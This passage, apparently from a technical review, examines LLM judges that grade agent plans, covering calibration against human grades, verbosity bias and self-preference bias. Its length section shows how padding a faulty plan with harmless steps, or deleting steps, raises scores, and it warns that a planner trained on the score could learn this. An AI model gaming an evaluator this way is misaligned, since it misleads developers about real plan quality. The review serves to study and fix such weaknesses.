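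The 80 validation plans give estimates of how well Claude Sonnet 4 identifies the plans that people put in the top two grades. People put 20 plans in those grades, and Claude put 24 there. Claude gave 19 of the 20 exactly the same grade as people did. People graded the other one "Very Good", and Claude may have graded it "Extremely Good" or below the top two. If Claude graded it "Extremely Good", it identified all 20 and wrongly put 4 of the other 60 plans in the top two grades, for a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 56/60 (0.933). If Claude graded it below the top two, it identified 19 and wrongly included 5, for a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 55/60 (0.917).

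For o3-mini, the first pair of estimates gives

(0.4975 + 0.917 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.917 − 1) ≈ 0.48

The second pair gives 0.46. The table applies both to five planners' results without lineages.

| Planner | Observed A+ rate | Corrected, first estimate | Corrected, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 49.75% | 47.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 41.12% | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.80% | 13.2% | 14.1% |
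| Nova Lite | 13.71% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.58% | −3.2% | −1.2% |

The correction barely affects the leader but cuts Nova Lite's rate roughly in half, because a weak planner has more bad plans that the judge can wrongly grade A+. The corrected rate for Llama 3.2 3B is negative, which is impossible, so it should count as zero. If none of its 197 plans deserved an A+, these error rates would still produce 13 to 16 false A+ grades. The judge awarded only 11, so all of them could be false.

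The order of the planners stays the same, since the formula treats them all alike. But the formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every planner's plans as on the validation plans. The results for Llama 3.2 1B are evidence against this, since it should also have received 13 to 16 false A+ grades but received none. Its plans were probably so bad that the judge easily rejected them. The plans from Llama 3.2 3B may also be easier to reject than the validation plans, in which case some of its 11 A+ grades are probably deserved.

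The validation plans are unusual because each was one revision away from the reference plan. The judge may promote faulty plans more often when they look nearly right, so the correction could be too large for planners whose failures are obvious. It could also be too small, since the researchers tuned the judge on these same 80 queries.

The sample is also small. If the judge wrongly promoted 5 of 60 plans, its long-run rate could plausibly be from 4% to 18%. With sensitivity fixed at 0.95, o3-mini's true rate would then be between about 41% and 50%, without allowing for chance in the A+ rate. "True" here means only the grade that trained annotators would give under the same rubric, which penalizes valid alternative routes.

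### Describing the levels and averaging the scores

Describing what each level requires can give scores a steadier meaning. *AdaPlanBench* does this for 1, 3 and 5 points on each quality. For feasibility, a plan gets 1 if it uses tools that aren't common in a home, and 3 if most of its tools are common but some may not be. The one-shot evaluator's F1 ranges have the same purpose, although the refund draft's grade shows that a judge may not follow them.

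Choi and colleagues tested how detailed instructions affect a judge's ratings of chatbot conversations. They made trivial changes to the judge's prompt, such as typos and extra line breaks, and measured how much its use of the scale varied. For GPT-4o's ratings of naturalness, detailed instructions cut this variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the judge to reason step by step cut it to 0.01. The same request raised GPT-4o-mini's variation from 0.21 to 0.47. Detailed instructions did little to help the judges tell good conversations from bad ones.

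The number of levels had more effect on reliability, which is the share of variation in the estimated quality that doesn't come from measurement error. A reliable judge can still consistently score too high. With five levels instead of three, the reliability of the coherence ratings rose from 0.79–0.86 to 0.90–0.95, depending on the judge. Seven levels brought no consistent further gain, so a developer may lose little by reducing the one-shot evaluator's seven grades to five.

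Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, breaks many ties. *G-EVAL* did this in 2023. A related method asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of a "yes" as the score. Girrbach and colleagues found that these methods improved average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points. But the "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they were poor measures of degrees of quality. These tests required an immediate rating, whereas the Observe.AI judge writes out its reasoning first.

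Averaging doesn't correct for a judge applying the wrong standard. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) graded news summaries with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, using probability-weighted average scores rounded to whole numbers. They compared the grades with experts' using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three qualities, but on fluency it was −0.419 for Gemma and −0.106 for Qwen. The rubric required summaries to have no formatting problems, and the summaries were all in lower case, so the judges may have penalized the lower case while the experts ignored it.

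### Using human labels

Human grades can correct a judge's wrong standard. Haldar and colleagues used 1,280 labeled summaries to train a simple statistical model that predicts experts' ratings from patterns inside the judge. On 320 test summaries, the model's alpha for fluency was 0.558 with Gemma as the judge and 0.600 with Qwen. The patterns inside the judges evidently contained information about fluency that their scores didn't convey. The test summaries shared some source articles with the training set, which may have helped the model. Gemma's own scores were still better than the model's predictions on factual consistency.

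This method needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. A developer can instead have people grade a sample of plans and compare their grades with the judge's output. This calibration set gives the one-shot evaluator's sensitivity and specificity. For the metric-wise evaluator, it shows which total score best separates the plans people accept from those they reject. The developer could then report the share of plans above that total, which is more informative than an average of 84.8.

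Eighty plans are too few for precise corrections. If people graded 300 plans below A+ and the judge still gave an A+ to 5 in 60 of them, the margin of error on that rate would shrink to about 3 percentage points. The sample should include plans from every planner, or at least from strong, middling and weak ones, to test whether the judge's error rates differ between them. Developers also need to recheck the calibration after changing the judge model or its prompt, because its error rates may change.

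### When people disagree

Calibration against human grades assumes that people agree on what a plan deserves. When they don't, a common shortcut is to compare the judge with a combined human grade, which can make the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ratings of commit messages, the short notes programmers write to explain code changes. Six people rated how well each of 400 messages explained the reason for a change. GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating, measured by alpha, was 0.75, compared with 0.69 among the people themselves, so GPT-4 seemed to outperform the human raters.

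The comparison is unfair because a median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than one person. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.78, and GPT-4's lead disappeared. The same problem affects the Observe.AI result in which the judge agreed with the final human grades more often than the two annotators agreed with each other.

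He and colleagues also propose a single score, human-ceiling agreement (HCA), which compares the judge with individual people. For each item *i*, it uses three average distances between ratings:

- *Cᵢ* is the distance between one person and another.
- *Dᵢ* is the distance between the judge and a person.
- *Rᵢ* is the distance between a random rating and a person. The random ratings follow the overall frequency of each human score.

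Each item has a weight *wᵢ*, equal to *Rᵢ* − *Cᵢ* or to 0 if that is negative. Items on which people agree closely therefore count most. The score is

HCA = Σ *wᵢ*(*Rᵢ* − *Dᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*(*Rᵢ* − *Cᵢ*)

A judge that rates at random scores about 0, and one that agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other scores 1. In an example from the paper, three people rate each item from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common overall.

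| Human ratings | *C* | *R* | Weight | Judge's rating | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not used |

The numerator is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1, or 2.67, and the denominator is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67, or 4.44. HCA is therefore 0.60, which puts the judge 60% of the way from random rating to human agreement. Most of the loss comes from giving a 4 to an item that everyone rated 5, an error that a ranking measure might not detect at all.

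A newer, stronger model isn't necessarily a better-calibrated judge. On the reasons in commit messages, GPT-4 had an HCA of 0.87, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had between 0.75 and 0.80. The comparison favors GPT-4 somewhat, because the original researchers had picked it as the best of several judges and prompts. But the newer models showed no consistent gain across the other tasks either.

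When people barely agree more than random ratings would, as with the readability of code, HCA's scale from 0 to 1 covers a very small difference, so even a score above 1 is weak evidence of the judge's skill. HCA also doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or severe, so developers should also report the average difference between the judge's ratings and people's. The researchers could calculate both measures for the one-shot evaluator from the grades the two annotators gave before the senior annotator settled their disagreements.

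## Length: how extra steps and extra words change each verdict

A plan's length can affect its score through the scoring formula or the judge. A formula may reward or penalize added steps even if the judge makes no mistakes. A judge may also score longer text higher than shorter text of equal quality, a tendency known as verbosity bias. The two Observe.AI evaluators use different formulas, so the same extra steps can raise one evaluator's verdict and lower the other's.

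### Adding harmless steps

In the metric-wise evaluator, harmless extra steps can raise a faulty plan's scores, because six of the seven scores measure the share of steps without a violation. Adding four harmless steps to a four-step plan with one violation raises that share from 0.75 to 0.875.

Suppose a planner copies the refund reference plan but writes "(2, 3)" in the last step instead of "(2)" and "(3)". This violates the format, and software that looks for the standard placeholders wouldn't insert the two results. The planner then adds LLM steps at the end, each tidying the wording of the previous step's output. The table gives scores assigned by hand under the published rules.

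| Tidying steps added | Format score | Metric-wise total | Precision | F1 | One-shot grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 95.0 | 75% | 75% | Acceptable |
| 2 | 16.7 | 96.7 | 50% | 60% | Bad |
| 4 | 17.5 | 97.5 | 38% | 50% | Bad |
| 8 | 18.3 | 98.3 | 25% | 38% | Very Bad |
| 12 | 18.8 | 98.8 | 19% | 30% | Extremely Bad |

The fault is the same in every row, and recall stays at 75% because the plan always contains three of the four reference steps. The one-shot grade therefore falls only because precision falls.

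The redundancy metric doesn't catch this padding, because each tidying step feeds the next and so contributes to the final one.

In general, if a plan with *n* steps loses *L* points on the six share-based metrics, adding *k* clean steps wins back

*L* × *k* / (*n* + *k*)

Doubling a plan's length with clean steps therefore halves the points it loses on these six metrics. Without lineages in its prompt, Nova Lite averaged 75.14 points and lost 21.76 on these metrics. Doubling the length of every plan this way would raise its average to 86.0, above the best average in the study.

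Adding useless steps to a plan can raise its total. The added steps lose points for redundancy, but they also make every other fault a smaller share of the plan. If a plan of *n* steps has lost *L* points, adding *k* useless steps changes its total by (*L* − 10) × *k* / (*n* + *k*). The total rises whenever *L* is more than 10, and every planner in the study lost more than 12 points on average.

Nothing suggests that the 14 planners padded their plans, since their prompts didn't include the scoring formula. Padding is a greater risk when developers train a planner to maximize the score, because the planner can learn to pad even if nobody intends it.

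The one-shot formula penalizes padding but has its own loophole. If the planner deletes the faulty last step, all three remaining steps match and F1 rises from 75% to 86%. The grade goes from "Acceptable" to "Very Good", although the plan no longer combines its two sets of findings.

The F1 formula also rewards some guessing. Adding a step raises the expected F1 if the step's chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 75%, a step with a 40% chance of matching is worth adding.

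### Adding words

Extra words inside a step should rarely help under the Observe.AI rules. The one-shot match rule ignores wording if the meaning is the same. In the metric-wise evaluation, more detail can only add trigger phrases or repeated filters, which lower the score.

Other formulas do reward extra words. In *PersonalPlan*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a planner for programming lessons. Part of its reward is the share of keywords from the learner's profile that appear anywhere in the plan. A longer plan has more room for those keywords, and this part of the reward doesn't penalize length.

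Under the Observe.AI rules, a higher score for a wordier but equivalent plan would be a sign of verbosity bias. Nobody appears to have measured this on plans, so the evidence comes from judges of other kinds of text.

### How strong verbosity bias is

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench's paired chatbot answers. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's choice. The highest was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.0035. They contrast this with literature from 2023 that reported that length explained 20–40% of the variance, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.63.

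The new correlations are so small that there is some reason to doubt the measure itself. With MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, a judge with no bias could easily show a correlation of 0.02 in either direction by chance. The pairs also aren't matched for quality. Some longer answers are better and others are merely padded, so a weak overall correlation doesn't show how a judge treats padding.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested padding more directly, with 50 pairs of answers, one an expanded version of the other. The expansions were meant to add no new facts, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The answers averaged 64 words before expansion and 178 after. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

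| Judge | Plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, scored criteria and both answer orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the plain prompt, three judges clearly favored longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the longer answer was the original, because the "expanded" version had come out shorter.

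All five judges could recognize when extra length was useful. Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. With the plain prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

The Observe.AI judge is also Claude Sonnet 4, and it writes out its reasoning before scoring. The last two columns are therefore a better guide to its behavior than the first, and they suggest at most a mild preference for length. This preference may not appear at all when the judge has a reference plan and strict rules for matching steps.

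Length also had little effect on single scores in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), where the correlation between an answer's length and its score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but scored no higher. These answers weren't matched for quality either, so a length bias could still be hiding real differences between the models.

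### Does scoring separate criteria help?

The closest evidence comes from Soumik's combined prompt, which asked for an overall verdict and scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, compared with the plain prompt. Some of the criteria may lead judges to reward extra text, but step-by-step reasoning alone accounted for most of the increase in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

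The same prompt that strengthened Claude's preference for length also raised its agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%.

This test put all the criteria in one prompt and had the judge choose the winner rather than using a formula, so it doesn't show how a metric-wise evaluator with separate prompts would perform. Separate prompts might reduce the bias for criteria such as dependencies, where the judge has specific errors to look for, but they might not, because every call still includes the whole text.

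### Results for short and long plans

In the Observe.AI results, 13 of the 14 planners had a higher A+ rate with either planner prompt when the reference plan had at most four steps than when it had more. The smallest Llama model scored zero whatever the plan's length. The table gives averages over all 14 planners, calculated from the results without lineages. The last four rows group the same queries by their longest chain of dependencies.

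| Queries | Average A+ rate | Average metric-wise total |
|---|---|---|
| Reference plan of 1–4 steps | 25.1% | 79.1 |
| Reference plan of 5–15 steps | 15.3% | 77.0 |
| No dependencies | 6.4% | 77.2 |
| Longest chain of one dependency | 27.9% | 79.5 |
| Longest chain of two | 27.1% | 78.1 |
| Longest chain of three or more | 12.1% | 77.5 |

The average A+ rate falls by about two-fifths on long plans, while the metric-wise total falls by only 2 points. (Some planners' names seem to be in the wrong rows of the published totals by plan length, but this shouldn't affect an average over all of them.)

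Scores based on the share of correct steps don't show how errors accumulate as a plan gets longer. Suppose each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct. The average share of correct steps is 95% at any length, but the chance that the whole plan is correct falls from 81% with four steps to 66% with eight and 46% with 15.

Short plans can be hard to match. Queries with no dependencies have the lowest A+ rate, although this is based on only about 28 queries. For example, a single T2S step could answer "What is the average call duration in the last week?" If a planner adds an LLM step to phrase the result, F1 drops to 67% and the grade is "Acceptable". If it instead fetches the IDs of last week's calls first and passes them to the T2S step, neither step matches and F1 is 0%. Both plans could get full marks from the metric-wise evaluator.

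### Why long plans get lower grades

The grade thresholds treat plans of different lengths unevenly, so a lower A+ rate on long plans doesn't prove that the planners are worse at writing them. Still, long reference plans usually belong to harder queries, and the planners probably do make more mistakes on those.

The next table assumes that the candidate has as many steps as the reference plan and that each step independently has a 90% chance of matching.

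| Steps in the reference plan | Wrong steps allowed for an A+ | Chance of an A+ | Wrong steps allowed for "Acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 81% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 66% | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 53% | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 85% | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 74% | 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 84% | 5 |

The chance of an A+ falls as plans grow to six steps, then jumps at seven because a plan with one wrong step can still earn an A+. If most of the long reference plans have five or six steps, the thresholds alone could explain some of the lower A+ rate. The published results don't report these lengths separately.

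The last column may explain why the pattern changes with a lower cut-off. Without lineages, five planners had a larger share of their plans graded "Acceptable" or better when the reference plan was long. For Claude Sonnet 4, this share rose from 68% to 89%. Most of its long plans were largely right, but few were close to perfect.

The match rule can also lower grades on long plans, because there are more ways to reorder, split or renumber their steps without making the answer worse.

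The judge is another possible cause. Two four-step plans have 16 possible pairs of steps to compare, and two ten-step plans have 100. Nathan and colleagues checked the judge on 80 plans averaging about five steps, but don't report its accuracy by length.

A developer could separate these causes by grading one expert's plans against another's. If the experts' A+ rate also fell on long plans, the match rule or the references would be at least partly responsible. People could then recheck the judge's step matches on a sample of long plans to find its mistakes.

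### Judges on long agent runs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested how well judges handle long inputs. In their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, the judge chooses the better agent run in each of 1,171 pairs. Each run includes the user's messages, the tool calls and the tools' responses. This task differs from grading a plan before anything runs, but it requires the judge to follow many connected steps.

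Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Probably few pairs are that long, since no single run has more than 30,000 tokens and most are much shorter.

The number of turns in the conversation had a less regular effect. Language-model judges chose correctly 60.2% of the time with one to five turns, 71.8% with 16 to 20 and 65.8% with more than 30. On planning tasks with a single user request, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.85% in the easy group to 62.18% in the hard one. The hard runs were over three times as long on average, but they also involved more constraints.

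An Observe.AI plan with 15 steps probably has fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the drop above 32,000 tokens doesn't apply to it directly. A long plan is more likely to cause errors because the judge has more steps to compare.

Wang and colleagues also describe an "effort bias". When a request needed no tools, judges often penalized a direct answer and preferred a run with unnecessary tool calls. A plan judge with the same bias might mistake padding for thoroughness, particularly if it has no reference plan.

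### Making scores less sensitive to length

The simplest way to prevent dilution is to deduct a fixed number of points for each violation. If the deduction is 5 points per format violation, the refund plan with the wrong placeholder still scores 15 out of 20 no matter how many tidying steps follow. But long plans have more chances for error, so this rule makes planners look worse on queries that need many steps. A plan with four violations would also score zero whether it had four steps or 15.

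Dividing by the length of the reference plan avoids part of this problem. With *v* violations and a reference plan of *r* steps,

score = maximum points × max(0, 1 − *v*/*r*)

The planner can't change *r*, so padding has no effect, but queries that need longer plans still get a larger allowance for errors. This option requires a reference plan.

A separate check for fatal faults also makes it harder for extra steps to dilute the effect of those faults on the score. In *PersonalPlan*, Wen and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the training reward if a plan has an invalid format, a cycle or an invalid tool assignment. This penalty stays the same however long the plan is. Another part of the reward is the share of declared dependencies that point to real steps, so adding valid dependencies can make each invalid one count for less.

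None of these changes penalizes padding. To do that, a developer could widen the redundancy metric to count any step the plan could drop and still answer the query. Code could first flag likely padding, such as an LLM step whose only input comes from another LLM step, and the judge could then decide whether the flagged step is useful.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests countering verbosity bias by adding a rubric criterion against unnecessary length or by adjusting scores for length. A crude adjustment, such as dividing a plan's score by its word count, would penalize plans for complicated queries, so it is safer to compare plans for the same query. Neither remedy is certain to work, and none of the prompting methods that Soumik tested consistently reduced the bias across judges.

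Developers can measure the bias in their own judge by making two altered copies of each plan in a sample, one with wordier instructions that mean the same thing and one with extra connected steps. The wordier copy should get the same score as the original, so any consistent increase is verbosity bias. For the copy with extra steps, developers can calculate how much the formula should change the score and attribute any further difference to the judge.

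Tests of a judge's accuracy also need good and bad plans of similar length, or a judge could do well just by choosing the longer one. Plan-RewardBench controls for this. In its easier planning tasks with several user requests, for example, the better runs average 3,405 tokens and the worse ones 3,431.

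## Self-preference: judges that grade plans from their own model family

Developers usually want a strong model as the judge, and that model or another from its family is often one of the planners. A judge has self-preference if it scores output from itself or its model family too high. A high score alone doesn't prove self-preference, because a strong model's plans may be good.

### Measuring the bias

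One way to separate bias from quality is to look only at work that is known to be faulty and count how often the judge passes it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call this the overestimation rate. For a judge *J* and a generator *G*, the model that wrote the output,

*O*(*J*, *G*) = criteria that *G* failed but *J* passed / all criteria that *G* failed

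A judge with a high rate on its own output may just be lenient with everyone. The measure of self-preference therefore compares that rate with the judge's average rate on models from other families:

self-preference ratio = *O*(*J*, *J*) / average *O*(*J*, *G*) over unrelated generators

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 15 of the 50 criteria that its own plans fail, or 30%. It wrongly passes 20% of the criteria failed by one unrelated planner's plans and 10% of those failed by another's, an average of 15%. The ratio of 30% to 15% is 2, so the judge is twice as likely to overlook a fault in its own plans as in theirs. A judge that wrongly passed 30% of every planner's failures would have a ratio of 1. To measure family bias, the researchers replace the numerator with the judge's average rate on plans from other models in its family.

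### Narrow criteria don't prevent it

Metric-wise evaluators answer narrow questions, which leave little room for taste when they have definite answers. Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges still show self-preference on such questions. They had 12 models from five families judge their own and one another's output on two benchmarks where a program can determine the correct verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, of which they used 177, with 5,685 tests. The judge had to decide whether the code would pass each test.

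The table gives the LiveCodeBench results for eight of the judges.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
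| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Pombal and colleagues report that judges can be more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the output is their own. On LiveCodeBench, six of the 12 judges exceeded 50%, GPT-5 by a very large margin. Judges also favored other models from their own family. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to overlook a failure by gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, as one by an unrelated model.

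A large ratio can still mean a small change in the score, so developers need to look at the rates as well as the ratio. GPT-5 failed only 337 tests and wrongly passed itself on 128 of them, which would add about 2.3 percentage points to its pass rate. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.3, but it wrongly passed itself on 1,629 tests, which would add 29 points.

Some of GPT-5's ratio also comes from how hard its mistakes are to spot, since strong programmers tend to make subtle errors that any judge could miss. To allow for this, the researchers looked at 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failing code as Claude's. Using the same tests for both models controls for test difficulty, but GPT-5's bugs may still have been harder to see.

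On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the highest was 1.47 and only two were above 1 by a statistically significant margin. GPT-5 failed 32 of the instructions, too few for a precise estimate.

Self-preference was much stronger when judges chose the better of two outputs than when they checked narrow criteria. But checking criteria did not clearly reduce self-preference compared with giving a single output one overall score, and asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than asking about all of them at once. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. This comparison covered only the nine open-weight models.

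Both Observe.AI evaluators avoid the worst design for self-preference, in which the judge chooses between two planners' plans. These results give no reason to expect the metric-wise evaluator to show less self-preference than the one-shot evaluator.

### When the criteria are subjective

HealthBench tests medical chatbots on 5,000 conversations, using criteria that range from factual accuracy to tone. No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference. They measured how far each judge's scores differed from the reference scores, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency or severity.

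Gemma 3 4B scored its own plans almost 11 points too high out of 100, and GPT-5 scored its own 4.6 points too high. Gemma 3 4B also gave the two larger Gemma models about 8 and 6 extra points. It gave less than 2 extra points to each of two Llama models with lower reference scores than its own, so leniency towards weak models doesn't fully explain its high self-score.

Five of the 12 judges scored themselves slightly low by this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 extra points but gave GPT-5 1.9, which does not suggest self-preference. The reference may hide some of the bias because most judges had a model from their own family on the panel. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

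Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health. It was also slightly stronger on negative criteria, which describe a fault and deduct points if the judge finds it. Negative wording raised the odds of a self-favoring error by about 8%. Six of the seven Observe.AI metrics similarly require the judge to look for violations.

### A test on plans

*Agent Planning Benchmark* includes a direct test of self-preference on plans, because Gemini 3 Pro judged human-labeled plans from 12 planners, including itself. The table shows the share of plans that people and Gemini each accepted from Gemini, the two other models in its family and the other nine planners.

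| Planner | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3% | 81.7% | +3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7% | 81.7% | +5.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 68.3% | +5.0 points |
| Average of the other nine | 52.4% | 56.1% | +3.7 points |

Gemini did not grade its own plans more generously than those of unrelated planners. The difference was larger for seven of the other 11 planners than for Gemini itself. The benchmark's researchers conclude that Gemini shows no significant self-preference.

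The test could easily miss a moderate bias, though. With about 60 plans per planner, 3.3 points is only two plans. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected plans also cancel out in this difference. People rejected 13 of Gemini's own plans. If Gemini accepted two of those and made no other errors, its overestimation rate on its own plans was 15%, about the same as its 14% rate across all planners. If it accepted four and rejected two good ones, the net difference would be the same, but the rate would be 31%.

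Small differences between a judge's ratings and people's can also matter when planners score similarly. People accepted five more of GPT-5's plans than of Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini, as judge, accepted only two more of GPT-5's plans than of its own. Gemini accepted one fewer of GPT-5's plans than people did, and GPT-5 was the only planner it underrated.

### Claude as a judge of Claude

In the Observe.AI study, Claude Sonnet 4 judged its own plans and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the planners' prompts had no lineages, its own plans ranked fifth of 14 with the one-shot evaluator and ninth with the metric-wise evaluator. With lineages, they ranked fourth with both evaluators, tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on the A+ rate.

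A judge can favor its own planner and still give it a middling rank, because the bias can lift the planner from ninth to fifth, or raise its score without changing its rank. For example, the validation plans suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 gives an A+ to as many as 5 in 60 plans that don't deserve one. It gives 29.95% of its own plans an A+, and correcting for that error rate lowers the figure to about 25%. If it made this error twice as often on its own plans, the corrected figure would be about 17%. It would still rank fifth, because the corrected figure for the next planner, Llama 4 Maverick, is only 14%.

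The study doesn't measure how often Claude overrates its own plans. No Claude model wrote the validation plans, so they show only how Claude grades other authors' work. Those grades supply only the denominator of the self-preference ratio.

The scores for tool-prompt alignment are more suggestive of self-preference. Without lineages, the three Claude planners take the top three places, with Claude Sonnet 4 first. Claude models may be good at choosing tools, but a Claude judge may also share their ideas about what each tool can do, including any wrong ones. The pattern is weaker with lineages, where the three come first, third and twelfth. It could also be a coincidence, since seven metrics and two prompts give many chances for one to appear.

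Family bias could affect the main result too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads the metric-wise ranking, but without lineages it is only half a point ahead of GPT-4o. A very small preference for Claude plans would be enough to create that lead. With lineages, it leads GPT-4o by 3.3 points, which is harder to explain by family bias.

Nathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Claude's and GPT-5's metric-wise rankings. This rules out a ranking driven entirely by Claude's preferences, but with 14 planners it corresponds to a typical difference of 3.6 places per planner. Claude could have moved planners from its own family up several places without lowering the correlation below 0.60.

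GPT-5 isn't neutral either, because four of the planners are OpenAI models. If Claude rated Claude planners higher than GPT-5 did, either judge could be biased. Human grades for a sample of each family's plans would show which. A judge from a company with no planner in the study, such as Google, would also help.

### References can carry a preference too

Even an unbiased judge can give one model family higher scores if the reference plans resemble that family's output. GPT-4o revised the test references, and if its revisions reflect its own style, such as how it divides a task into steps, planners with a similar style would match more of the reference steps.

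The A+ rates are consistent with self-preference. With both planner prompts, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all OpenAI models, have the three highest rates. OpenAI-style references could also help explain why o3-mini does well with the one-shot evaluator but badly with the metric-wise evaluator, which relies less on the reference. But these three models may be good planners, and GPT-4.1 nano, another OpenAI model, has a low A+ rate.

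Changing the judge wouldn't remove this kind of preference, because every judge would compare the plans with the same references. The study's public data allows a better test, because people revised the reference plans for 100 queries and the GPT-4o loop revised them for the other 100. If OpenAI planners have a larger advantage on the second set, the references probably favor them. The test would work best on queries of similar difficulty.

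### Possible causes

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognize their own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. Recognition may not cause the bias, since recognizable outputs could differ in other ways.

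Length is one such difference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio across all 12 judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own outputs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because faults are harder to find in long code.

The bias may also arise because judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the bias should disappear when a judge compares equally predictable outputs. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, but still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench.

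A third explanation is that the model makes the same mistake when generating and when judging. If it misreads a programming problem, it may write the wrong code and then approve it for the same reason. This could explain why self-preference was so much stronger on LiveCodeBench than on IFEval, where a judge can check for commas without solving a problem. Similarly, a model that misreads what T2S can do could assign it to track a customer's change of mood, then approve that step as a judge. Clear tool descriptions and a reference plan should reduce such errors, but only if the judge uses them.

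### Hiding the author and changing the judge

Leaving the planner's name out of the prompt is sensible but doesn't eliminate self-preference. The judges in Pombal and colleagues' tests showed it even though their prompts named no author. Another model could rewrite all the plans in a uniform style, which might make them harder to recognize but could also introduce or repair faults. The Observe.AI format already removes much of a planner's style because its plans are short instructions in a fixed structure. Hiding who wrote a plan doesn't help if the judge shares the planner's misunderstanding.

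More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce self-preference either. On IFEval, setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason at low, medium or high effort raised its accuracy from 84% at the default setting to about 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

Using a judge from a different family than the planners removes the most direct cause of self-preference. If the planners include every major family, developers can instead use several judges and exclude each one from grading plans from its own family. Different judges then grade different planners, so a planner could gain an advantage from being assigned more lenient judges. To correct for this, developers would need to have all the judges grade some of the same plans and adjust the scores for each judge's leniency.

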